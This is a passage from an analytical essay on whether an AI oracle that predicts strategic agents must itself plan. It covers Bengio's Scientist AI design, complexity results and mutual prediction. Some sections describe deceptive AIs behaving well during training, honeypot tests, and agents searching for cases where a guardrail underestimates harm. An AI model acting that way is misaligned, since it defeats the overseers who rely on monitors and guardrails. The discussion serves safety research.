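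Sunder (2022) is himself more cautious than the 1993 result might suggest. He writes in *Importance of Being Intelligent* that some important market outcomes are robust to how intelligent the traders are, and others are sensitive to it. An oracle would therefore have to identify which kind of outcome a question concerns. The firm that wants to cut its price is asking about the sensitive kind, because no market rule sets the rival's reply. Whether the firm earns 40 or 31.25 depends on what one competitor decides.

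Institutions other than markets also make people easier to predict. Commenters under *more on predicting agents* gave schools and legal systems as examples. A small child might give any answer to "two plus two", while an adult will say four. But this example also supports the opposing view, because predicting an adult's answer to a harder sum means doing the sum.

### Whether one step is already a plan

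In the 2016 thread, Dewey forecast that learned models without built-in planning would increasingly predict human decisions. This is weaker than the claim that regularities are enough, because the forecast could come true even if those models learned to plan during training. The pricing line and the guessing game are stronger evidence for the view, because in both cases a simple formula predicts well and clearly does not search.

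But one objection is that even predicting guesses in the guessing game involves planning. Nagel describes a level-1 guess as a "naive best reply" to random behaviour. A level-1 player wants to win, considers what the others will do, and picks the number that best serves that goal. A predictor that calculates her guess of 33.3 has made the same calculation, so it has computed a plan for her, though a very small one.

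One reply is that the predictor can store this step as the rule "multiply 50 by the fraction" and apply it with one multiplication, without comparing any guesses. The players may be using a rule of thumb too. A player's own guess is part of the average, so with 17 players the exact best response to an average of 50 from the others is about 32.7, slightly below the rule's 33.3. Nagel considered the same correction for later rounds and saw no indication that anyone tried to compute it.

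Nagel's explanation of those later rounds doesn't involve best responses. In one session, the average was 37.7 in the first round and 20.2 in the second. Suppose a player in that session guessed 30 in the second round, which is 0.80 of the first-round average. The target was two thirds of 20.2, or 13.5, which is only 0.36 of the first-round average. Because the player guessed too high, Nagel's rule predicts that she will choose a smaller proportion of the previous average in the third round, which means a guess below about 16 (0.80 × 20.2).

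Among players who had not just won, 73% of choices in the one-half and two-thirds versions fitted this rule. The result is modest, because the rule predicts only the direction of the change, and assuming that the proportion always falls would have been right 58% of the time. Still, the rule describes how people adapt to each other without computing a best response for anyone.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between remembering and planning in animals. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, in Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Anthony Dickinson's view that two separable processes, one goal-directed and one habitual, control behaviour aimed at an outcome. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may keep pressing after it no longer wants the food. Both processes can produce the same action in familiar conditions, so predicting familiar behaviour does not require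 knowing which process produced it.

The reply works only when there is a step to remember. In a game the predictor has never seen, the level-k model implies that a level-1 player will choose the best response to level-0 play, but the predictor still has to find that response. A program that could do this for any game would be a planner that looks one step ahead and accepts whatever goal the rules of the game specify. People who think regularities are enough can therefore use level-k reasoning to defend stored rules for familiar games, but not as a general method of prediction unless they allow some planning in the oracle.

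Their opponents also have to concede that if one or two steps of reasoning predict most people best, a useful predictor does not have to plan as well as the best planners do. Searching until it finds the ideal action may even make its forecasts worse. How much planning it needs depends on how far ahead the agents it predicts think, much as Taylor suggested.

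## The view that a predictor can model planning without having goals

Some researchers accept that a good predictor may model other agents' planning but deny that it would therefore choose its outputs to serve goals of its own. On this view, an oracle forecasting a rival's price for a firm could plan as the rival would without having any goal for what the firm does next.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has developed this view most fully, in a research programme called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) claimed that a system can model agents scientifically without being one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gave the mathematical version. It distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. An honest predictor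 can forecast threats, lies and plans, and even the effects of its own answers, because forecasting an effect is different from choosing to bring it about.

Proponents of Scientist AI think today's language models pick up goals in two ways. Developers train the models to continue human text, which plausibly teaches them to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then often reward the answers that human raters prefer, which trains the models to have a certain effect on their readers. Scientist AI is an attempt to remove both influences.

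### From text to probabilities

The design starts before training, when software rewrites almost every sentence in the training data as a record that somebody said it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states on a particular date that its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company made the statement, but it leaves open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Bengio and colleagues call this step epistemic contextualization and describe what it has to achieve, but they do not provide an algorithm for it.

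The step matters for strategic agents because much of what they say is strategic. Suppose the manager of the rival firm announces, "We will respond to any price cut." A language model trained to imitate managers might continue in the same confident tone, but Scientist AI has to explain why she said it. She may mean it, or she may be bluffing to prevent a cut. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could account for the evidence, which must always include the possibility that her claim is true. The predictor then assigns a probability to each statement.

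The target for these probabilities is the Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would believe after starting from a given set of assumptions and taking all the data into account. In symbols,

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n),

where P_0 is the prior (the probabilities before seeing any data) and D_n is the dataset of n records. Say the prior gives even odds that the rival would respond to a cut. Rivals that would respond make announcements like this one 80% of the time, and rivals that would do nothing make them 40% of the time. After the announcement, the probability of a response is

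(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

If the rival responds, it sets its best price of 4.25 and the firm earns 31.25. If the rival does nothing, the firm earns 40. The expected profit is therefore about 34.2, less than the 36 the firm earns now.

The design lets the predictor get the 4.25 from a formula or by search. The predictor uses the manager's aims only to help explain the evidence, and its forecast would be the same whatever anyone wanted the firm to do.

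The Bayesian posterior is an example of a predictor that represents planners but has no goals. Given a prior and data, it is a fixed mathematical function that gives a probability for what a rival will do, however cunning the rival is. A rigged prior could still slant the answers, so Bengio and colleagues require a neutral one. But nobody can compute the posterior for anything as large as the real world. An actual oracle would be a neural network that approximates it, and the network could have goals that the posterior lacks. The argument therefore depends mostly on how developers train the network.

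### Training without a stake in the outcome

Developers would score each candidate predictor Q with a function J that measures how far its answers are from the posterior. The score is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question. Because there is a single best solution, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that the system will become both safer and more accurate with more computing power. The paper contrasts this with evidence that current systems tend to become more prone to deception when developers use more computing power to train them.

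Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers to reward, rank or select a predictor based on what happens when people act on its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out subtler practices, such as saving several versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts do best after release, since a forecast can do well by influencing the people who read it. Developers may use records of what happened after release to train a later predictor. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including what would happen if it published a particular number.

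They call such training consequence-invariant, meaning that swapping two futures with the same past and equal prior probability does not change a predictor's score. If the swap did change the score, the scoring would favour one future for some reason other than the evidence.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of a move up equals the oracle's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. An oracle steering the number towards 10 would publish 3/4 whenever the number was below 10, including at 5 and at −5. But if up and down are interchangeable, a forecast of 3/4 at 5 requires a forecast of 1/4 at −5, so an oracle with this symmetry cannot steer towards 10 from both places. It could still steer towards 0 by publishing 1/4 at 5 and 3/4 at −5, and they acknowledge that the symmetry does not protect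 against this.

They also require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Removing every reward for steering therefore removes only one reason for training to produce a predictor that steers, and doesn't show that no trained predictor will.

### Putting the planning outside the predictor

A system that only assigns probabilities cannot run a business or decide what to investigate next. In Scientist AI, any agency that people need goes into a scaffold of ordinary code that they can read and audit. The scaffold proposes actions and uses the predictor to estimate what each would do. Karnofsky's loop over possible actions would belong in this scaffold.

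The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail. In Lu and Bengio's example, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold compares these estimates with limits that people set in advance.

The guardrail also applies to the oracle's answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold compares the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. It compares them in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which increase much more when a probability rises from 1% to 2% than when it rises from 50% to 51%. The rise from 1% to 2% takes the log-odds from −4.60 to −3.89, an increase of about 0.70, so the scaffold would withhold the answer if the limit were 0.5.

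The guardrail does choose outputs by their effects, but unlike a hidden goal, its criterion was written down by someone and can be inspected by others. It still relies on the predictor's own estimate of harm, so a predictor with a hidden goal could get a dangerous answer past it by underestimating the danger.

### The safety bound

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a predictor of that kind. It says that at every step t of training,

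probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers.

If we repeatedly filled a network with random weights and sorted the resulting predictors into bands by their score on J, some fraction of each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest of those fractions. Training does not pick at random from within a band, so it could make dangerous predictors more common than they are among the randomly weighted networks. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times more common training can make them.

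If one random predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

The proof is short. At any step the predictor falls into some band, and within each band the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands has the same bound. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

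The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many wrong answers that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They present the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

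A goal inside the predictor would make the errors dependent. Suppose a network had learned one rule, to rate a reply as safe whenever it makes a user more reliant on the chatbot. That rule could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one random predictor in a million had learned this rule, R_shell would be at least about 10^−6. Bengio and colleagues allow for something similar in an appendix to their paper, where they note that their estimate of rarity can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where a great many networks get similar scores.

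The case for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal about which predictors would cause harm, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident. This is plausible, but such accidents are hard to rule out in advance. Researchers could look for them by testing whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, also predict which networks are dangerous. They could also search a narrow band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. In practice, researchers cannot compute either factor directly.

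Bengio and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare but have not shown this for any specific scenario. Their accuracy results hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. They measure harm by the posterior's estimate, so their bound does not cover dangers that the data fail to reveal. Their analysis also excludes honest mistakes, misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. The last is a significant omission for strategic questions because competing firms may each consult a predictor.

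The paper also reports no experiments. It advises against starting from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people, so results from current models are only indirect evidence about the kind it proposes. It does suggest retraining a language model on the kind of data its approach uses, to test whether this improves safety and accuracy.

### Whether training could produce a goal anyway

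Taylor's point that a predictor must decide what to compute leads to the objection that a sufficiently good predictor will probably end up pursuing accuracy as a goal. Training shapes all its decisions about what to compute so that they improve accuracy. If the predictor became able to improve its accuracy in other ways, such as by acquiring more computing power or making people easier to predict, using them would be a natural extension of what it already does. On this argument, hard subjects also favour general goal-directed reasoning, because it still works where simple rules fail.

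The usual reply is that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors. A predictor is unlikely to become a flawless schemer in one step, and training would correct the errors a clumsy one makes. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, but the predictor reports 0.6 because the lower number would calm people down and make later questions easier. If its penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.22. Because the training data are fixed, later questions never become easier to offset this increase, so each adjustment pushes the report back towards 0.7.

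This correction works only if the predictor schemes during training. A predictor that reported 0.7 throughout training and began distorting its answers after release would avoid the penalty. But training data also can't rule out a predictor that crashes after release or answers every question with an irrelevant image, and failing to rule out a behavior is not by itself a reason to expect it.

The comparison with crashing goes a bit too far, though. Training wouldn't reward a mechanism for crashing on release, but it may well reward a planner, because planning helps to forecast planners. If that planner accepts different goals, as the route-finder did in the example of the woman leaving the station, the predictor already has most of what an agent needs. It would still have to apply the planner to a goal of its own, and training never rewards it for doing that. But modelled planning may make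 output selection easier to reach by accident, and neither side has an experiment that shows how much easier.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a related worry that training might produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues an objective its developers did not set. They trace this worry to 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They first reply that the bound covers this case, because the predictor must give a coordinated set of wrong answers to do serious harm, whether the cause is an inner optimiser or an ordinary error. They argue that such sets are rare. This reply is only as reliable as the estimate of R_shell, which is hardest to trust when there is an inner optimiser.

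Their other reply relies on the Explainer. When the system reasons through explicit statements, the predictor has to assign each one a probability, and those probabilities determine the answer. A hidden plan would either appear among the statements, where people could find it, or make the probabilities inconsistent, which J penalises. But a network may represent things that it cannot express in words. Bengio and colleagues therefore concede that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.

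Raymond D, commenting on the 2025 proposal in an online forum, raised a difficulty that could arise without a hidden goal or an inaccurate prediction. He thought a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself. Any mismatch between its model of the world and reality could then produce the equivalent of a persistent goal. This might happen, for example, if an oracle with several self-consistent predictions to choose from always favoured the same kind. The 2026 design gives that choice to the scaffold, which has to use explicit criteria.

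*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested making predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, calls it philosophically difficult to want an AI that can predict the world but cannot model itself. The 2026 version avoids this difficulty because its predictor must be able to forecast the effects of its own published answers. Safety then has to come from the predictor being indifferent to its influence instead of unaware of it, and indifference is harder to check.

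### Honest forecasts of dangerous planners

Even a predictor with no goals can be dangerous if people ask it about a system that has them. If the rival hands its marketing to a powerful AI system, and the firm asks the oracle what that system will write to its customers, an accurate answer is the message itself, as persuasive as the AI system could make it. Similarly, a forecast of the plan a hostile AI would recommend contains a hostile plan.

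If the firm asks whether the AI system's claims are true, recording text as "someone claimed x" lets the oracle answer without assuming they are. This protects the firm less when it asks about the system's words or plan, because a correct answer has to reproduce them. The firm would then depend on the guardrail to detect the danger and withhold the answer.

*Agents vs predictors concrete differentiating factors*, a follow-up to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, asks how people could tell such a predictor from a real agent. It compares a deceptive agent, which behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later, with a predictor that predicts what a deceptive agent in its position would do. The two may behave identically, and either would be dangerous if it acted directly in the world.

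A deceptive AI and a system that only predicts what a deceptive AI would do should respond differently to evidence, however. Suppose researchers prove that most deceptive AIs trained in similar ways end up with goal X. The deceptive AI has no reason to change its own goal, but the predictor should start predicting an AI with goal X. Nobody can observe such goals directly, so a practical test would use helpful behaviour instead. Researchers would tell a system what most helpful AIs do and measure how much its behaviour changes. A predictor should change more than an agent that is trying to be helpful, though the agent will change somewhat too, because what other helpful AIs do is evidence about what helps. The test can therefore only rank systems against each other, and it fails if a system does not believe what it is told.

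Another test uses a honeypot, a situation designed to convince a system that it is no longer being tested. Suppose 99% of deceptive AIs would recognise the trap. A particular deceptive agent is a single member of that group, so 99% of the time the trap catches nothing. A predictor that represents the whole group should give some weight to the 1% that would fall for it. If researchers draw 500 independent samples from such a predictor, the chance of seeing at least one bad response is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. (With Scientist AI they could skip the sampling and ask for the probability.)

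Anyone can also try a version of this test on an existing language model by writing a prompt full of examples in which the model behaved badly. An agent that wants to behave well should ignore the examples, while a predictor should conclude that it is probably predicting a bad agent and keep behaving badly.

All of these tests become less reliable if the system has information about them, because a capable deceptive agent could copy a predictor's responses. They are still useful for studying internal planning because they test what it is for, rather than whether it occurs. Both systems being compared may contain a planner with the goal X, but in the predictor that goal is a hypothesis about someone else, which new evidence can replace.

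### Agents built around the predictor

The guarantees apply only to the predictor, not to everything people might build with it. Karnofsky's loop, with the firm's profit as its goal, would turn even a perfectly honest predictor into a planner for the firm. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can be agentic even if the predictor inside it is not, and they leave the safety of such systems to other work.

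In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that his approach is more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, and said he could have communicated this better. His presentations had focused on predictors without hidden goals that people could use as safe oracles, while the demand is for agents. He suggested that in the short term, a non-agentic predictor could improve the guardrails companies already use to monitor agents they do not trust.

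*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the programme does not account for the consequences of its own success and will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. This could happen when the predictor is used as a guardrail, because an agent that needs approval for an action has a reason to search for cases where the predictor underestimates harm. The predictor could then approve harmful actions even if it has no goal of doing so, since the bound does not cover questions chosen by an adversary.

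## How much computation predicting a strategic agent takes

The argument that predicting planners requires planning assumes there is no quicker way to predict a planner's decision than to search for a good decision oneself. The only support for this assumption in the 2016 thread was that people solve hard problems by planning. Computer scientists have proved theorems about how much computation such decisions take, and these are a better test of the assumption.

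### Predicting the winner and choosing the move

Suppose two perfect players take turns at a board game that cannot end in a draw. Each player has at most b legal moves per turn, and the game lasts at most T turns. A predictor answers one kind of descriptive question, "Who wins if I play this move?" Someone who wants to win can ask it about each legal move and play one for which the answer is "you", so at most b questions will find a winning move if there is one. This is the same loop as in Karnofsky's program, with winning as the goal.

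The conversion also works in the other direction. Given a program that returns the best move in any position, one can find out who will win by having it play both sides until the game ends, which takes at most T calls.

Suppose a game lasts 10 turns, with 30 legal moves at each turn. A program that predicts the winner can be used to choose a move by running it once for each of the 30 options, and a program that chooses moves can be used to predict the winner by running it once for each of the 10 turns. Without either program, checking every line of play would mean checking 30^10 lines, or about 5.9 × 10^14, which would take almost 19 years at a million lines a second.

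Prediction and planning are therefore about equally hard in such a game. If there were a quick way to tell who wins, a player could choose a move quickly by using it 30 times. So an oracle doesn't save much computation by only forecasting what perfect players will do.

But the two tasks can also be equally easy. Suppose there are 21 counters on a table, two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last one wins. There are 223,317 ways to play this game, yet dividing the number of counters by four is enough to predict the winner and choose a move without looking ahead. A player who faces a multiple of four loses, because the opponent can always bring the total down to the next multiple of four. The first player should therefore take one counter and leave 20.

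The equivalence also requires answers about the position after each possible move. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, a short argument shows that the first player can always win from an empty board. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first could place a stone anywhere and then use the same method, since an extra stone never hurts. This argument identifies the winner without identifying a winning move, and nobody has found a complete winning strategy for large boards. Forecasts can also be easy when the players are unequal, since anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing what either will play.

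### How hard perfect play can be

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a problem requires grows with its size, n. As Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), theorists generally call a method efficient if the steps grow no faster than a power of n, such as n², and inefficient if they grow exponentially, like 2^n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 1.3 × 10^30. An efficient method that calls another efficient method is still efficient, so converting between forecasts and moves keeps a method efficient as long as b and T also grow no faster than a power of n.

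A board of fixed size has a fixed number of positions, so theorists study games on boards of n × n squares. Hex on such boards is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that Hex is in the class and that a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into a question about who wins at Hex, so an efficient method for Hex would solve them all efficiently. Aaronson considers it an extremely secure conjecture, by the standards of the field, that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

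If games can go on for any number of moves, n × n chess is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Some problems in EXP provably have no efficient solution, so no efficient program can determine who wins from every position, whether or not it uses search. In games that long, playing out a best-move program may take exponentially many turns, so only the conversion from forecasts to moves is sure to remain efficient. With a moderate limit on the number of moves, chess is PSPACE-complete, like Hex.

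Firms and governments often act at the same time instead of taking turns. A common forecast for such cases is a Nash equilibrium. Every game with finitely many players and actions has one if the players may choose at random, but finding one can be hard. In the 1990s, Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems called PPAD, largely to describe how hard this is.

A maze illustrates PPAD. The maze has a vast number of numbered rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out, and a short program tells you where the doors of any room lead. You start in a room with a door out but no door in. The path from there must end somewhere, so at least one other room has exactly one door, and your task is to find such a room. Following the doors will eventually lead you to one, but if the room numbers have 100 digits, you may have to pass through more rooms than anyone could visit. No known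 method solves all such mazes efficiently, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2006) that finding an equilibrium of a four-player game is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as the maze. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), two groups soon independently extended the result to three players. Chen and Deng then proved it for two. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives a similar theorem for approximate equilibria, in which each player could still gain a little by switching actions. With two players and n actions each, finding one is still PPAD-complete if the permitted gain shrinks as one over a power of n.

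The hard part of these games is finding strategies that are best responses to each other. Planning in the narrow sense, which means finding a best response when the other player's action probabilities are known, is easy. With 100 actions each, it takes 10,000 multiplications and a comparison of 100 totals. A predictor could therefore contain an excellent planner and still be unable to forecast the equilibrium.

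### Stored answers, typical cases and limited agents

These theorems set a minimum amount of work for any method. A predictor could avoid search by storing the winner for every position in a table and looking up the answer. For the game with 30 moves and 10 turns, the table needs at most about 2 × 10^13 entries, or 20 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a few hard drives. With 40 turns, it could need about 4 × 10^57 entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

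Aaronson describes a similar table for conversation, which lists what a person would say next after every possible exchange of up to 10^20 bits. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to pass for human, but it would not fit inside the observed universe. Someone also has to fill in such a table, and for a hard game that is when the computation is done. An oracle with the table does no planning when it answers, and nobody could give the table a new goal.

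A compact predictor must exploit some regularity in the problem, but this need not involve search. The size of these tables does suggest an argument for modelled planning, similar to a reply to the philosopher John Searle that Aaronson discusses. Searle argued that a program could converse perfectly without understanding anything. His critics replied that this seems plausible only if we picture something like a giant table. To explain how a compact and efficient program could do the same, they said, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Similarly, a predictor small enough to build cannot store every answer if it forecasts planners correctly in a huge range of situations. It has to work the answers out, and planning is an obvious way to do that. But the rule for the 21 counters is also compact, and it compares no options.

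The theorems are also about worst cases. They rule out an efficient method for every position on every size of board, but an efficient method could still handle nearly all the positions that come up in practice. The proof for equilibria constructs games that simulate a computer circuit gate by gate, and a tariff dispute is unlikely to have that form. The equilibrium of the two firms, where both charge 4, can be found by solving two linear equations.

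Most importantly, real agents can't solve hard problems either. Aaronson sees excellent reasons to believe that people cannot efficiently solve NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. If finding the best tariff were such a problem, the ministry would not find it, and the oracle would only have to forecast what the ministry settles for. Players who cannot compute an equilibrium also have no obvious reason to play it, and people often stop after a step or two of reasoning. The amount of computation the agent does therefore matters more than the difficulty of the problem. A predictor that had the agent's program and information could run the program itself, so it never needs much more computation than the agent. It is less clear whether it could predict the agent with much less.

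### Forecasting an agent faster than it thinks

Some agents cannot be predicted with substantially less computation than they use themselves. In 1965, Hartmanis and Stearns proved the Time Hierarchy Theorem, which says that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input.

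The proof constructs an agent that does the opposite of what a forecaster predicts. Suppose a rival firm sets its price with a program that reads a file of n characters about the market and has n³ steps to decide whether to cut the price or hold it. A forecaster wants a program that always predicts that decision correctly in n² steps. For a file of 1,000 characters, the firm's program has a billion steps and the forecaster's has a million.

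The rival's program looks in the file for the text of a forecasting program. If it finds one, it runs that program on the file, which it has plenty of time to do. It then does the opposite of the forecast, holding if the forecast is "cut" and cutting if the forecast is "hold". This same rival therefore makes every fast forecasting program wrong about at least one file, the one that contains that program's own text. The full proof also allows for the extra steps needed to run one program inside another.

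Some agents with limited computing power therefore can't be forecast reliably in much less time than it takes to run them. This supports the claim that there is no shorter route, but only for agents with this sort of structure. The rival above might be easy to forecast on every file that contains no forecasting program. It also isn't a planner, because it has no goal and doesn't compare prices by their results. The theorem therefore shows that forecasting the rival takes a lot of computation, but not that any of that computation is planning.

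Proving the same thing about ordinary planners seems infeasible. Aaronson describes huge obstacles to proving that even well-defined problems have no efficient solution, and sees little hope of proving it for human conversation. Someone can show that a shortcut exists by producing one, such as the formula (12 + p)/4, but those who deny that shortcuts exist can only point out that nobody has found them.

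Poker players benefit from being hard to predict, but many strategic agents have reasons to be predictable. A central bank that wants calm markets may publish the rule it follows. A firm that hopes to deter price cuts benefits if competitors can easily tell that it will match any cut. Such agents may choose simple policies so that forecasters with less computing power can predict them.

### Whether running a copy counts as planning

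A predictor that runs a copy of a planner is doing modelled planning by definition.

A predictor could carry out planning even if it were only following instructions. A clerk could work through a chess program with pencil and paper without knowing that the symbols stand for pieces. The clerk would not be trying to win, but the program would still be comparing moves. The comparison might also be hidden. Aaronson mentions encryption methods that let a computer process data without decrypting it. If a predictor ran its copy of the agent this way, an engineer who inspected it would see gibberish, although the planning would be going on inside.

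How much the copy matters for safety depends partly on whether the original has a goal that can be replaced. The minimax program has one, but the pricing formula doesn't. A copy also plans no better than the original given the same time, so an oracle that forecast only mediocre planners by copying them would contain only mediocre planners.

An oracle usually won't have the agent's program to copy. It may have the program of a rival AI system whose code is public, but it has to build an approximation of a ministry from what the ministry has said and done. That approximation may or may not use search.

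### Agents that predict each other

Strategic agents also forecast one another, which can lead to an endless regress. In the pricing example, a predictor can stop after a few rounds of this reasoning, because each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the equilibrium price of 4. If the firm charges 6, the rival's best response is 4.50. The best response to 4.50 is 4.125, and the next two are about 4.03 and 4.01.

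In matching pennies, two players' reasoning about each other never settles on a choice. Each player shows one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player expects heads, she shows tails. The first player, expecting this, also shows tails, so the second should switch to heads, then the first should too, and the cycle repeats. If each player is a program that runs the other's program to predict its choice, neither program finishes.

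In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues instead studied players who learn to predict each other. They built on Kalai and Lehrer (1993), who showed that players in an endlessly repeated game will eventually play an approximate equilibrium if each starts with a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using.

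Suppose a firm gives a 1% chance to the idea that its rival matches every price cut, and a 99% chance to the idea that the rival flips a coin each time. After ten cuts, all matched, the first idea has a probability of

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5^10) ≈ 0.91.

If the firm had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero forever.

Giving every player a grain of truth is difficult because the players' beliefs have to cover a class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for someone with those beliefs. This is possible for small classes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate, but each gains in any single round by defecting. One such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who is fairly sure that the other will first defect in round 10 should start defecting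 in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class.

Large classes of strategies tend to fail. If the class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, no ordinary program can weigh all of them and find the best reply. The resulting strategy is therefore outside the class, so the other players have assigned it zero probability. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first rich class that works.

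The solution uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can consult, not an AI system that answers questions. A program can query it to find out whether some program, possibly itself, will produce a given output with probability above p. The oracle's answer must be correct if the probability is above or below p, but can be random if it is exactly p.

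That exception lets the device handle an agent that does the opposite of what is predicted. Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program will output "heads" more than half the time, then outputs "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. If the device answers yes 70% of the time, the program outputs "heads" only 30% of the time, so the device should always have answered no. The device is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs "heads" half the time, and "50%" is a correct forecast, although nobody can predict any particular output.

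Wyeth and colleagues used such a device to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best strategies for players who treat every strategy in the class as possible. These players approach an equilibrium in repeated games whose rules they know. A variant that explores more does so even when the players don't know the game at first.

These results show that mutual prediction can be consistent, but not that anyone has enough computation to do it. Some reflective oracles are computable "in the limit", meaning a program can produce better and better approximations but can never determine how close they are. All the players also have to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify that assumption for people.

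The random play in matching pennies also depends on an exact tie, because players who maximise their expected winnings randomise only if heads and tails are worth the same to them. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that tiny random changes to the payoffs destroy such ties. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their set-up does not allow arbitrary changes and because the reflective oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two values are equal, which does not happen with real payoffs.

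### Predicting one's own plans

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extended this approach to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Standard game theory predicts that two copies of a program playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma will both defect, but these agents can cooperate. So even a predictor that knew both players were ideal reasoners would need to know which theory of rational choice they followed.

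Meulemans and colleagues avoid the regress by having their agents consult a shared predictor whose forecasts already account for the agents' predictions of each other. They compare the predictor to a neural network trained on records of agents that have been predicting each other. The network returns a forecast without running one simulation inside another. If the forecast is imperfect, the network can reason explicitly through a few rounds of "she expects me to expect". This extra computation can bring the forecast closer to the ideal, even though it adds no information.

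The comparison is an analogy, not an experimental result. The ideal agents are incomputable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version will probably lack the grain of truth. They leave open how quickly its forecasts would deteriorate. They also acknowledge that the agents' consistency is in a sense precomputed, because all the agents must use the same device.

An agent can also use self-prediction to replace search with learning. It first compares its possible next moves, assuming it will then play as usual. Once it has learned to predict these improved choices, repeating the comparison is equivalent to looking two moves ahead, and a third round is equivalent to looking three moves ahead. In the game with 10 turns and 30 possible moves per turn, ten rounds would be enough for perfect play with only 30 comparisons per move. But this works only if the agent has learned the right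 value for every position, of which there are up to 2 × 10^13, so the searching is done during training instead.

This process may not succeed for the much more general agents that Meulemans and colleagues study. Their proof for agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead needs a technical condition on how well the agents judge moves they would not normally make. The researchers show that this condition fails for the broad beliefs their theory recommends. The condition is not needed if the agents explicitly plan further ahead over time.

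## What game-playing programs show about predicting opponents

Chess allows a fairly direct test of whether planning improves predictions of planners. A neural network can learn how people tend to play from billions of recorded games, and computers are very good at searching chess positions. Researchers can train a network on human moves, add search, and check whether its predictions improve. If predicting planners requires planning, search should help, and should help most with players who plan furthest ahead.

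### Human moves without search

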